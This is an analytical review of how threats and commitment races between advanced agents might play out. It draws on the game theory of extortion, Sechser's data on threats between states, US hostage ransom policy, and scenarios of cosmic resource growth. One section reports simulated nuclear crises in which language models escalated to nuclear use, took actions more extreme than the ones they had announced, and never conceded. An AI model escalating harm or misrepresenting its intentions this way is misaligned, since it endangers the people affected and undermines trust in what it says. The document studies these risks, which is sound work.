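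Agents could also acquire such preferences by accident. Clifton and colleagues observe that training AI systems to outperform their opponents may reward spite, because harming an opponent improves a system's relative score. Even if Alice valued each dollar Bob lost at only 5 cents, destroying his $10,000 would be worth $500 to her, exactly the cost of pressing the button. Clifton and colleagues also describe unforgiving agents, who would rather punish others indefinitely than accept a settlement they dislike. They think it quite unlikely that an agent would have preferences so strong that it would lose nothing from conflict, but weaker ones still make agreement harder.

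### Commitments that stay open to revision

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. A sensible target would use the rule described earlier, giving in just rarely enough that an opponent gains nothing by demanding too much. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one particular game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic problem remains unsolved, and said he had described only properties that a solution should have.

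Kokotajlo expects agents who deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races well, but isn't confident that the first advanced AI systems will be such agents. He has also given a reason for optimism, which is that early commitments benefit an agent only if others adapt to them. If most agents have learned or evolved ways to resist exploitation, an agent that tries to bully them will waste resources, start fights and perhaps provoke others to unite against it.

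Agents might also make commitments that allow for what they learn later, for example by committing to a procedure instead of a particular demand. Two agents could each promise that, when they meet, they will agree on a shared picture of the world and then apply an accepted bargaining rule to it. Neither would have to decide in ignorance how much to demand. But they would still have to accept the same procedures and rules, and Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war over that kind of difference.

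Clifton and colleagues suggest adding further levels of bargaining. If two agents' first commitments conflict, a second set specifies how to resolve the conflict. If those conflict too, the agents move to a third set, and so on. This helps only if their commitments become compatible at some level. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, could provide another safeguard. However, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* notes that the case for agents adopting them depends on assumptions that need further study.

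Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. During the delay, agents could see what others had committed to and withdraw commitments that would lead to disaster. In Chicken, a driver would throw the steering wheel onto the back seat, where they could still retrieve it. But the delay could create a new race over who withdraws first, and an agent that expects to win the original race has little reason to accept the delay.

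*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist outside influence by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

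Agents who already understand one another are more likely to avoid carrying out threats. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to the other's strategy. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that players who know each other well enough to reach one in a single encounter could often also reveal their inner workings, and use this transparency to agree on something better. But this doesn't help agents who commit before they understand one another.

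### Reputation, mistakes and rival threateners

A threatener may carry out a threat to influence people other than its target. Fearon notes that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to avoid appearing weak, and that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue. Suppose Alice expects to threaten ten more people, and pressing the button now would reduce the share who refuse from 30% to 20%. Her average gain from each person would rise by $150, or $1,500 in total, which is more than the $500 cost of pressing the button.

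Baumann thinks a reputation for carrying out threats usually backfires. Agents who can inspect one another should have even less reason to build one, because an agent that can prove its resolve directly doesn't need to demonstrate it by doing harm. The motive could remain strong where inspection is difficult.

Capable agents can also make mistakes. A device that punishes refusal might fail to register a payment, or a target might mistake a sincere threat for a bluff. Clifton adds that advanced AI systems may not behave like the rational agents of game theory, particularly if humans share control of them or training has given them a complicated set of rules of thumb. Greater capability should reduce such errors, but an agent that has made an irreversible commitment can't correct the ones that remain.

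Several threateners could also target the same person. If twelve people each demanded $1,000 from Bob, he could pay at most ten of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the term "threat auction" for cases where threateners try to outdo one another with ever larger threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well, because the more threateners there are, the more a target gains from refusing them all. But threateners who had committed before learning about their rivals might still have to carry out their threats.

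A single threatener could face a similar problem with several targets. If Alice threatened ten people with the same values, each might refuse in the hope that the others would pay enough to satisfy her. Anyone who paid might lose their money and suffer the harm anyway. Baumann thinks this could make such threats less attractive. But if Alice still made the threat, all ten might refuse, even if each would have paid if threatened alone.

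## What the record of human and AI threats shows

The evidence comes from political scientists' catalogues of threats between states, governments' responses to kidnappers, and simulated crises in which researchers had language models make the decisions. None of it covers threats between agents far more capable than people, which nobody can observe. The evidence bears on three factors in the threat share: how often parties in conflict make threats, how often targets refuse, and how often threateners then follow through. These rates can differ widely because a threatener doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds.

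### Threats between states

The main dataset is political scientist Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). A compellent threat is meant to make its target change something, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to make it leave things as they are. Sechser counted a threat only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and signaled, through words or troop movements, that it would use force if the other refused. He excluded threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, and cases in which a state had already seized what it wanted.

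These rules stipulate that the baseline is whatever was physically the case before the demand, regardless of who was entitled to what. The American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 therefore counts as a compellent threat, even though Iraq had just invaded. Many people would call that demand a response to aggression, so the dataset mixes extortion with something closer to retaliation.

Sechser found 210 episodes, about 2.5 a year. They cluster in troubled periods. There were 25 from 1920 to 1924, as new states in Eastern Europe fought over borders, and the number peaked from 1935 to 1939, as Germany and Japan expanded. The target complied fully in 87 episodes (41.4%).

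In the same article, Sechser compared these episodes with two larger collections of disputes and crises, which allows a rough estimate of how often conflicts lead to threats.

| Question | Evidence for 1918–2001 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a conflict involve a threat? | 124 of 1,881 military disputes (7%), or 117 of 435 crises (27%) | The answer depends on what counts as a conflict |
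| How often does the target not comply in full? | 123 of 210 threats (59%) | Some of these targets conceded part of what the challenger demanded |
| How often does the challenger then use force? | Sechser coded the use of force in each case, but the article gives no rate | Challengers sometimes use force before the target's final answer |

The missing third figure matters most here. It would be hard to calculate even from the full data, because Sechser's indicator covers violent force at any point in an episode, including any limited force a challenger uses to show that it is serious before the target gives in.

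A later analysis sets an upper limit on the share of threats that led to force. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. More than 30% of the threats succeeded, so fewer than 70% can have led to any use of force. The real share must be smaller, since challengers sometimes did not carry out a threat after the target refused. In 1979, for example, Iran rejected American demands to release the hostages it held at the embassy in Tehran. It freed them in 1981, but by then the threat of force had faded.

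Other refusals ended in war. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland in 1939 to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Stalin wanted to avoid a war, partly because Britain, France or the United States might intervene. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to learn what Finland would accept, once pointing to places on a map and asking "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked in November, and perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died. Finland eventually ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, so both sides would have done better with an agreement.

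Such cases are not rare in recent history. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* traces American operations in Afghanistan, Serbia, Libya, Syria and Iraq (twice) partly to failed threats.

The review also shows how much success rates depend on judgement. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain calculated that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. The Cold War figure rests on only eleven cases, and Sechser disputes three of the successes, including a nuclear ultimatum to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. Without those successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27% and the apparent decline almost disappears.

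### Taking by force and punishing

States that carry out threats often gain something, unlike Alice when she presses her button. The Soviet Union suffered heavy losses in its war with Finland but won the land it had demanded, and the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks. Sechser's dataset separately records whether challengers took by force what the target had refused to hand over. These are executed threats, but the threatener may have had reason to attack even without having made a threat. They therefore probably overstate how often states would carry out a threat that could only punish.

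Some threats of war are insincere because the leader making them hopes that the target will refuse and so provide a pretext to fight. Sechser suggests that Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 was one of these. The dataset keeps potentially insincere threats because insincerity is often clear only in hindsight.

Nuclear threats are more like Alice's button. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that a nuclear weapon is poorly suited to seizing a city or rescuing a hostage, since it would destroy the thing in dispute. It can punish, but using it would do enormous diplomatic and political damage to the user. They find that leaders rarely mention nuclear attack when they make demands, and that having nuclear weapons doesn't make a state's threats more effective. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20% of cases and others in 32%, a gap that is not statistically significant after accounting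 for other factors. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record gives the sceptics some support, because it suggests that threateners avoid committing to purely destructive acts that would badly harm their own interests. It is weaker evidence about threats that the threatener could carry out with little harm to itself.

### Threats that never enter the record

Historians can count only the threats that states made and somebody wrote down. This creates selection effects, distortions that arise because observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones.

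Suppose that 80 of 100 possible targets would refuse a demand. The threatener recognises 70 of these 80 and leaves them alone. It threatens the remaining 30 targets, and 10 of them refuse. A third of the threatened targets therefore refuse, although four-fifths of all possible targets would. Now suppose that half of the 20 targets who give in do so privately, and those threats are never recorded. The historical record then shows 20 threats and 10 refusals, a refusal rate of one in two.

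Neither observed rate is a good guide to what would happen if threateners became better or worse at choosing targets. Leaving out hopeless threats makes targets look more compliant than they are, while leaving out quiet successes has the opposite effect. Sechser notes that the older collections probably miss some of the most successful threats, which brought immediate compliance, and some that targets ignored. The newer dataset is meant to correct this, but contemporary news reports document more than 90% of its cases, so secret demands may still be missing.

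Threateners also adjust what they ask for, which may explain why challengers that outspent their targets on the military won full compliance in only 36% of episodes, compared with 60% for other challengers. In Sechser's bargaining model, stronger states fail more often because they can take more risks.

Invented numbers can illustrate the model. A challenger disputes territory worth 100 units with a target that may be weak or tough, and it can't tell which. Each side has an even chance of winning a war. Whoever wins, fighting would do 20 units of damage to the challenger, 20 to a weak target and 10 to a tough one. The challenger can demand 60 units, which either type would concede, or 70, which only a weak target would. A refusal leads to war, which is worth an average of 30 units to the challenger. Demanding 70 is therefore better on average only if the chance that the target is tough is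 below 25%.

A stronger challenger might have a 60% chance of winning and lose only 10 units by fighting, whatever the outcome, while a weak target would lose 30 and a tough one 15. War would then be worth 50 units to the challenger on average. It could demand 75 units, which either type of target would accept, or 90, which only a weak one would accept. Demanding 90 is better if the chance that the target is tough is below 37.5%. If that chance is 30%, the first challenger makes the safe demand and never has to fight, whereas the stronger one takes the risk and goes to war three times in ten.

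The same reasoning implies that a reputation for toughness can make a target look compliant, because threateners ask it for less and so it agrees more often. Fearon has similarly shown that, in the crises that occur, deterrent threats should fail more often when there were already signs that the defender cared about its ally, such as a formal alliance. Challengers who were put off by those signs would never have started a crisis.

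Selection doesn't explain everything. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. If nuclear-armed states failed because they made harder demands, their share should have been the higher one. Targets may also resist strong challengers because they expect further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, finds that states give in more readily when they do not expect to be challenged again. Historical targets therefore faced a problem like Bob's, in which the threatener keeps the button after Bob has paid.

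Threats may even strengthen a target's will to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) calls this effect provocation and explains it by concern for reputation and honour. The paper also considers whether the pattern could be an illusion, caused by threats being more common in disputes where the target was already determined to resist.

### When refusal is a declared policy

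Advocates of refusing every threat expect threateners to learn to leave a firm target alone. Kidnapping offers a rough test of this, because the United States has a declared policy of making no concessions to terrorists who take its citizens hostage. Defenders of the policy argue that ransoms fund further terrorism and give kidnappers a reason to seize more Americans.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report from the think tank New America, examined what happened to Western hostages after 2001. Americans were around one in five of those taken but almost half of those murdered (41 of 90). These figures imply that an American hostage was roughly three times as likely to be murdered as another Western hostage.

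Another possible cause, according to the report, is the prominent role of the United States in the world, which makes its citizens attractive targets for groups that want to make a political statement. Some captors may have killed Americans for that reason, whatever the US government offered. But the report concludes that strict refusal contributed to the failure to recover hostages, and it finds no clear evidence that the policy made kidnappers target Americans less often.

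Refusal may still have some deterrent effect. Nobody can count the kidnappings that the policy prevented, and without it Americans might have made up more than a fifth of hostages. Some other statistical studies find that concessions encourage further kidnappings, while others find little sign that refusal deters them.

One country's refusal might also achieve little because kidnapping would remain profitable as long as other governments or families paid. If kidnappers seize Westerners without knowing their nationality, and a fifth turn out to be American, the American policy reduces their average expected ransom by only about a fifth. All potential hostages would share this small benefit, while the harm would fall on the Americans already in captivity.

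This evidence shows more clearly that refusal changed who bore the harm than that it reduced the number of threats. When some targets give in and others refuse, a target can't rely on refusing to protect it, particularly if threateners choose their victims before they know who will refuse. The result might be different if everyone refused, or if kidnappers could tell in advance who would.

### Language models in simulated crises

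Experiments with AI systems avoid some of the problems of historical data, since researchers can record every threat and repeat a crisis with different players. The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The scenarios included disputes over resources, tests of an alliance and fears of a first strike.

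On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. Both players moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see whether the other had backed down. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program also randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones, and only the affected player knew that the change was accidental.

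| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats were far more common than the acts they threatened, at least at the top of the scale. The percentages correspond to 18 occasions on which a player threatened a strategic attack or went further. Three of these ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose this deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves to that level.

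The threats seldom worked. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, including both signals and strikes, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. When a player had used tactical weapons, the figure fell to 18%. Opponents that de-escalated only fought less fiercely. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

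Announcements were also unreliable. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases at medium levels of escalation and in 60% at high levels. When two copies of Claude played each other, their high credibility did not prevent the game from reaching nuclear use by the fourth turn.

Deadlines strongly affected GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all the games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore carry out threats in another.

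Earlier experiments found similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models (2025)* describes one in which five models managed a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. In another, models differed widely, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models responded to a crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than human experts did.

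These results show that language models can threaten, refuse and escalate without being told to at each step, but not how often they would do so if the harm were real. Payne's players had assigned roles, including a leader described as risk-tolerant, and every game ended with a winner. A compromise that suited both sides had no obvious reward, which may be one reason no player conceded anything. Payne suggests two others: training may make escalation easier for models to learn than capitulation, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

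Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise rates, and there are now more capable models than the ones that played. Bargaining experiments, such as those on surrogate goals, test a safeguard and were not designed to measure how often agents would carry out threats of their own accord.

### What carries over to far more capable agents

The best-supported lesson is that threats can be carried out even when both sides have time to talk and good reason to settle. Stalin had months to negotiate and still misjudged Finland, which had good reason to hide how much it would concede. More capable agents would have the same reason to hide what they would concede, though they might find it harder to do so.

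Rates are much less likely to carry over, since they vary even among human institutions. *Ballots and Blackmail*, which studies the same kind of interstate threats, finds that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely to threaten each other than other pairs of states are. If political systems make that much difference, we have little reason to expect agents with different minds and histories to threaten each other as often as twentieth-century states did.

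The stakes also differ. Territory featured in 59% of Sechser's episodes, and an army can take territory by force. An agent that threatened to create suffering would usually gain nothing directly by carrying out the threat, which makes it more like Alice than Stalin. But a state that attacks a neighbour risks its soldiers and perhaps its survival, whereas a very powerful agent might be able to cause great suffering while losing little itself.

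Commitment may be the largest difference. Sechser observes that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open. Some leaders can therefore back down quietly after a refusal. An agent that had irrevocably committed to carrying out its threat could not back down, though fewer targets might refuse it.

Sechser's data can illustrate how these effects trade off, although the follow-through rate has to be assumed. If 59% of targets refuse and threateners carry out half of the refused threats, about 30% of all threats are executed. Binding commitments would raise the follow-through rate to 100%, so the share of threats executed would fall only if the refusal rate dropped below about 30%.

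## Whether threats grow with resources

A civilisation that spreads to other galaxies might control billions of times more resources than one confined to the solar system. Whether this growth makes threats less important depends on the threat share, the fraction of all resources that agents use to carry out threats. The share could stay constant, rise or shrink towards zero. The numbers below are invented.

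| | Total resources | Spent on executed threats | Threat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After growth, constant share | 10 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| After growth, rising share | 10 million | 1 million | 10% |
| After growth, shrinking share | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% |

As a civilisation grows, the harm from threats becomes negligible relative to everything else only if the share of resources devoted to threats keeps shrinking towards zero. If the share stays constant and threats did more harm than everything else did good at the start, they will still do so after growth, and the future will be worse by a larger amount. Even with the shrinking share in the table, agents devote 100 times as many resources to threats as they did before growth.

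### Why linear values suggest a constant share

Suppose Alice demands an amount *D* and would lose *C* by carrying out her threat. If a fraction *q* of targets refuse, threats pay on average as long as

*q* < *D* / (*D* + *C*)

With a demand of $1,000 and a cost of $500, the limit is two-thirds. If growth multiplies both amounts by a billion, the billion cancels out and the limit doesn't change. The demand is also still a tenth of what Bob would lose, so if both agents have linear values, neither has reason to choose differently. Pressing the button still uses up 2.5% of their combined wealth.

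Growth could also produce more pairs like Alice and Bob, each no richer than before. A thousand times as many pairs would carry out a thousand times as many threats, but each threat would use a thousandth of its previous share of the total, so the threat share would again stay the same.

This derivation is an illustration, not a published result, but economists have found a similar pattern in models of arming. In *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two equal rivals who each divide *R* units of resources between weapons and useful production. They then fight over everything they have produced. If *G*<sub>A</sub> and *G*<sub>B</sub> are their spending on weapons, the first rival wins with probability

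*G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *G*<sub>B</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how much an advantage in weapons helps. In equilibrium, each rival spends a fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources on weapons, which is half if *m* is 1 and a fifth if *m* is 0.25. Better weapons technology raises this share, but wealth doesn't affect it. The model covers preparation for conflict, not executed threats, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons spending affects the chance of winning.

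### Baumann's conditions for feasible extortion

Growth can change the threat share if it affects some of the stakes more than others. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers a way to check this, using three ratios:

- The threatener's possible gain divided by its possible loss. Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500, so her ratio is 2.
- The target's loss from giving in divided by the further loss from refusing and suffering the harm. Bob loses $1,000 by paying and another $9,000 if Alice presses the button, so his ratio is 0.11.
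- The harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. Pressing the button costs Bob $10,000 and Alice $500, which gives 20.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. During the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could sensibly demand money by threatening to drop a nuclear bomb, because the other could retaliate and the threatener had too much to lose.

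| Change to the example | Threatener's gain / loss | Target's loss from paying / further loss from refusing | Harm to target / cost to threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Every amount is a billion times larger | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Bob is certain to use his own button | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Pressing the button costs Alice only $50 | 20 | 0.11 | 200 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |

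The last ratio is harder to use when the parties care about different things, because it compares one agent's loss with another's and so needs a common unit. Money works as that unit in the example, but there is no obvious unit for comparing Bob's horror at suffering with Alice's spending. The ratio is also redundant if the demand is a simple transfer of money, because it is above 2 whenever the other two conditions hold.

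Greater resources would also let Alice make larger threats. Baumann points out that a larger threat makes giving in look better to the target, but takes more of the threatener's resources to carry out. Alice therefore wouldn't necessarily make the largest threat she could.

### Rich agents who have enough

A threatener with satiable values may lose interest in extortion as it grows richer. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes Ben Garfinkel (not the Garfinkel who wrote *Economics of Conflict*), who observes that prosperity gives people more to gain by robbing or extorting their neighbours, but also makes them more satisfied with what they have. He argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

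Suppose that each doubling of Alice's wealth adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and that a threat would make her 10% richer but might get her killed. If she is 10 times as rich as someone whose life is barely worth living, she should accept a risk of death of up to about 4%. If she is 10 million times as rich, she should accept only about 0.6%, because she has a much better life to lose and the extra 10% still adds the same amount to it. With linear values, she would accept a risk of 9% or 10% at either level of wealth.

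The argument works only if she risks something that matters more to her as she gets richer, such as her life. If she stood to gain 10% of her wealth or lose 5%, the gain would matter just as much relative to the loss at any level of wealth, even though each extra dollar would matter less to her as she got richer.

Boehmer and Sacko (2023) argue in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War* that high and sustained growth can make war more likely, because it makes leaders and the public more optimistic about using force. Trade and democratic neighbours reduce the danger. Their argument is about growing quickly, so it is compatible with Garfinkel's claim about being rich, but it suggests that the period of expansion could be especially dangerous.

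The satiation argument also has to apply to the agents who control most resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most cosmic resources to serve the preferences that satiate most slowly. If 99% of people were content with the solar system and 1% wanted every galaxy, that 1% could end up with nearly everything, and threats among them would largely determine the threat share. Assadi adds that quick satiation is a feature of present human psychology and could change. In one scenario he describes, competition gradually favours agents who use everything they have to reproduce and claim more space.

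Population growth could also defeat the argument. Assadi suggests that today's prosperity may be brief, and that population may eventually grow until people again live near subsistence. Total resources could then be enormous even though nobody had enough.

Satiable values have a different effect on targets. If Bob already has all he needs but hates suffering as much as ever, he minds paying less as he gets richer, so he is more likely to give in. Fewer refusals mean fewer executed threats, but they also make him a more attractive target.

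### A single early settlement

If agents divide all future resources in one early settlement, the number of disputes need not grow with the resources. Suppose talks fail while the parties control only the solar system, and they carry out their threats. Even if they used up all the solar system's resources, that would be a negligible fraction of the resources in 20 billion galaxies. The threat share would be close to zero as long as the survivors could still settle those galaxies.

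This is an inference from the timing Forethought describes, in which most bargaining takes place before widespread space settlement. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't make the argument themselves, but they do suggest that agreement might be easier early on. People don't yet know what they will want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a general procedure now than once they know whom it favours.

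The inference fails if the parties can pledge resources they don't yet have. Alice could commit to using 1% of her future galaxies for whatever Bob hates most if he refuses her demand. The harm from carrying out this threat would grow in proportion to her territory.

Such a threat might be hard to believe. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threateners sometimes show their resolve by carrying out part of a threat, which they can't do if the threat concerns the distant future. But Assadi suggests that artificial general intelligence could preserve complex values indefinitely, since it need not age and could correct errors in its own data. Alice might then entrust her threat to a system that would still carry it out billions of years later. An early settlement makes the threat share shrink only if the settlement also prevents or resolves disputes over pledges like this one.

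### One dominant power

A power with no rivals has nobody to threaten it. Assadi considers how a world government might arise by agreement, or by conquest after one country's economy has grown much faster than the rest. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that now produces 15% to near-total dominance.

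However, no government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. Assadi adds, crediting Lukas Finnveden, that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Assadi is discussing competition in general, but the same limits apply to threats.

Concentrating power to avoid threats also makes it less likely that anyone with the right values has power at all, as Forethought notes. Suppose, for example, that each powerful party has an independent 1% chance of holding the right values.

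| Number of equal powers | Chance that at least one has the right values | Pairs that could threaten each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 45 |
| 100 | 63% | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 499,500 |

Parties with the right values hold 1% of all power on average in every row. Dividing power among more parties makes it more likely that these values have some influence, but doesn't increase their average influence. The benefit of dividing power therefore depends on moral trade, which could let a party with 1% of the resources achieve much more than 1% of the possible value. If rival linear values leave little room for trade, dividing power creates far more opportunities for threats without giving the right values more influence on average. If trade works well, concentrating power in a single party would avoid those threats but give up most of the chance of a very good future.

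These calculations treat the parties' values as independent. If the parties came from similar cultures or trained their AI systems in similar ways, adding more of them would do less to ensure that the right values were represented.

### Defence over cosmic distances

Groups that are easy to defend may be able to ignore their rivals. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese, who faced no competition from farmers until ships could reach them. Distance might similarly protect civilisations in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them. A threatener could then neither deliver a demand to another group nor collect what it had demanded.

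Before then, it is uncertain whether defence will be easier than attack, and Assadi leaves the question open. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), an analysis of deterrence between civilisations, assumes that no defence is guaranteed to work every time. It also notes that some habitats in the outer reaches of a star system could survive a first attack, so the victim might be able to retaliate.

Greater investment doesn't reliably favour defence either. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that the effect of investment varied widely between military technologies, and that investment in missiles probably favours attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that they also found that extra investment in cyber conflict tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low.

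More fundamentally, defences can't prevent harm that a threatener does at home. If Bob hates suffering, Alice can create it in her own galaxy, where strong defences would stop him from intervening or punishing her. Easy defence would therefore make it harder to threaten Bob's property, but it could make threats to create suffering more feasible, because Alice would have less to lose.

Distance might still help Bob by slowing the exchange. If Alice sent a demand to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, she would wait 5 million years for a reply. *MAD with Aliens?* notes that civilisations so far apart could hardly verify each other's statements without a visit. That would make it harder for Alice to prove her commitment and for Bob to prove that he would refuse or had paid.

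Some supporters of expansion see little to worry about. *The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of space settlement, says that concern about the suffering it might cause rests on negative utilitarianism, which prioritises reducing suffering over creating happiness. But someone who gives the two equal weight still has reason to ask how fast threats would grow. The paper accepts that interstellar conflicts could involve realistic weapons but dismisses fears of weapons that destroy galaxies.

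### More parties to deter threats, and more to make them

A population that punishes extortion can make it unprofitable. Baumann thinks retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. Suppose each onlooker would cost Alice $100 if she pressed the button. Five onlookers would raise her possible loss from $500 to $1,000, which equals her possible gain, and a hundred would raise it to $10,500. If the number of onlookers grew along with the civilisation, threats could become steadily less attractive.

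This protects people with unusual values only if onlookers object to extortion itself. Baumann distinguishes such an objection from objecting to a particular harm, which protects only those who care about the same things as everyone else. However, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) found in *Extortion* that gangs that extort shops may increase their activity in response to more police protection.

A larger population also contains more possible targets. In *Credible threats in extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1997) modeled a gang that first invests in its ability to punish victims, who are unsure how much it has invested. They found that with few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion, while with many, extortion occurs and some violence is expected in every equilibrium in which each player acts in its own interest at every stage.

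The number of targets could affect whether threats are profitable. If Alice has to spend $5,000 on equipment and then gains an average of $550 per target, she needs at least ten targets to make a profit. More targets also make a reputation more valuable. If pressing the button once costs her $500 and earns her an extra $150 from each later target, as in the earlier example, a million later targets would bring her an extra $150 million. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* observes that the United States and the Soviet Union had no other rivals of comparable power during the Cold War, so they had little need to show an outside audience that their threats were credible.

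The number of possible disputes can grow faster than the number of parties. Two parties form one pair, while 1,000 parties form almost 500,000. If every pair were equally likely to carry out a threat, and each executed threat used the same fraction of one party's resources, the share of all resources used on executed threats would be 999 times as large with 1,000 parties as with two, rising from 0.001% to about 1%, for example. The share can't keep growing this way indefinitely, because no party can use more than it has. If distance limited each party to dealing with a few neighbours, the share would stay roughly constant as the number of parties grew.

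More territory therefore need not make threats more common if the same few parties control it. The danger is growth that brings many more parties into contact before they can organise against extortion.

### Cheaper harm and stronger commitments

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some harm may take very few resources to create. Better technology could reduce the resources needed as a civilisation grows, though they don't argue that it will. If pressing the button cost Alice $50 instead of $500, threats would remain profitable until about 95% of targets refused.

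Suppose 80% of targets refuse. If carrying out a threat costs $500, Alice makes no threats. If it costs $50, each threat gains her an average of $160 and destroys an average of $8,000 of her targets' money, while she spends an average of only $40 per threat on carrying them out. The lower cost raises the threat share slightly but increases the harm a great deal.

The share of resources used for threats could fall without any reduction in harm. If 30% of targets refuse, Alice makes threats and does the same damage whether harming them takes the larger or the smaller amount of resources, but in the second case she uses a tenth as much. A shrinking share is reassuring only if it falls faster than the resources needed to do a given amount of harm.

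Growth may also provide better ways to make commitments. Assadi describes treaties in which each country deposits a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Wealthier parties could afford larger deposits. When Assadi wrote, decentralised escrow services, which hold such deposits without a bank, mostly served ransomware and other crimes. Assadi also describes robots that rivals build together to enforce their deals.

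Assadi is interested in these tools as aids to cooperation, and does not argue that they would increase the threat share. But a party could use the same tools to bind itself to a threat. They may also be easy to subvert. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. If commitments become easy to make before they become easy to verify, agents could bind themselves to more threats without convincing more targets to give in.

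### When shared needs run out

People with very different values agree today that health, wealth and freedom are important, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to weaken once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure might then try to create beings in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfying preferences might see little worth in beings that have hardly any.

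They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If reflection resembles a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use this to argue that people will probably not converge on the right values, but they don't apply it to threats. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* explains why threats become more feasible as values diverge. When people share many values, a threat against those values also harms the threatener. As their values diverge, Alice can more easily find something that Bob hates and she doesn't mind, so she has less to lose by threatening him.

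Values might instead converge. Assadi suggests that many political disagreements could turn out to be about facts, and that better social science might settle them. People might also discover moral truths as they discover physical ones, or reach similar views by reflecting on what they already care about. He doesn't predict which of these will occur.

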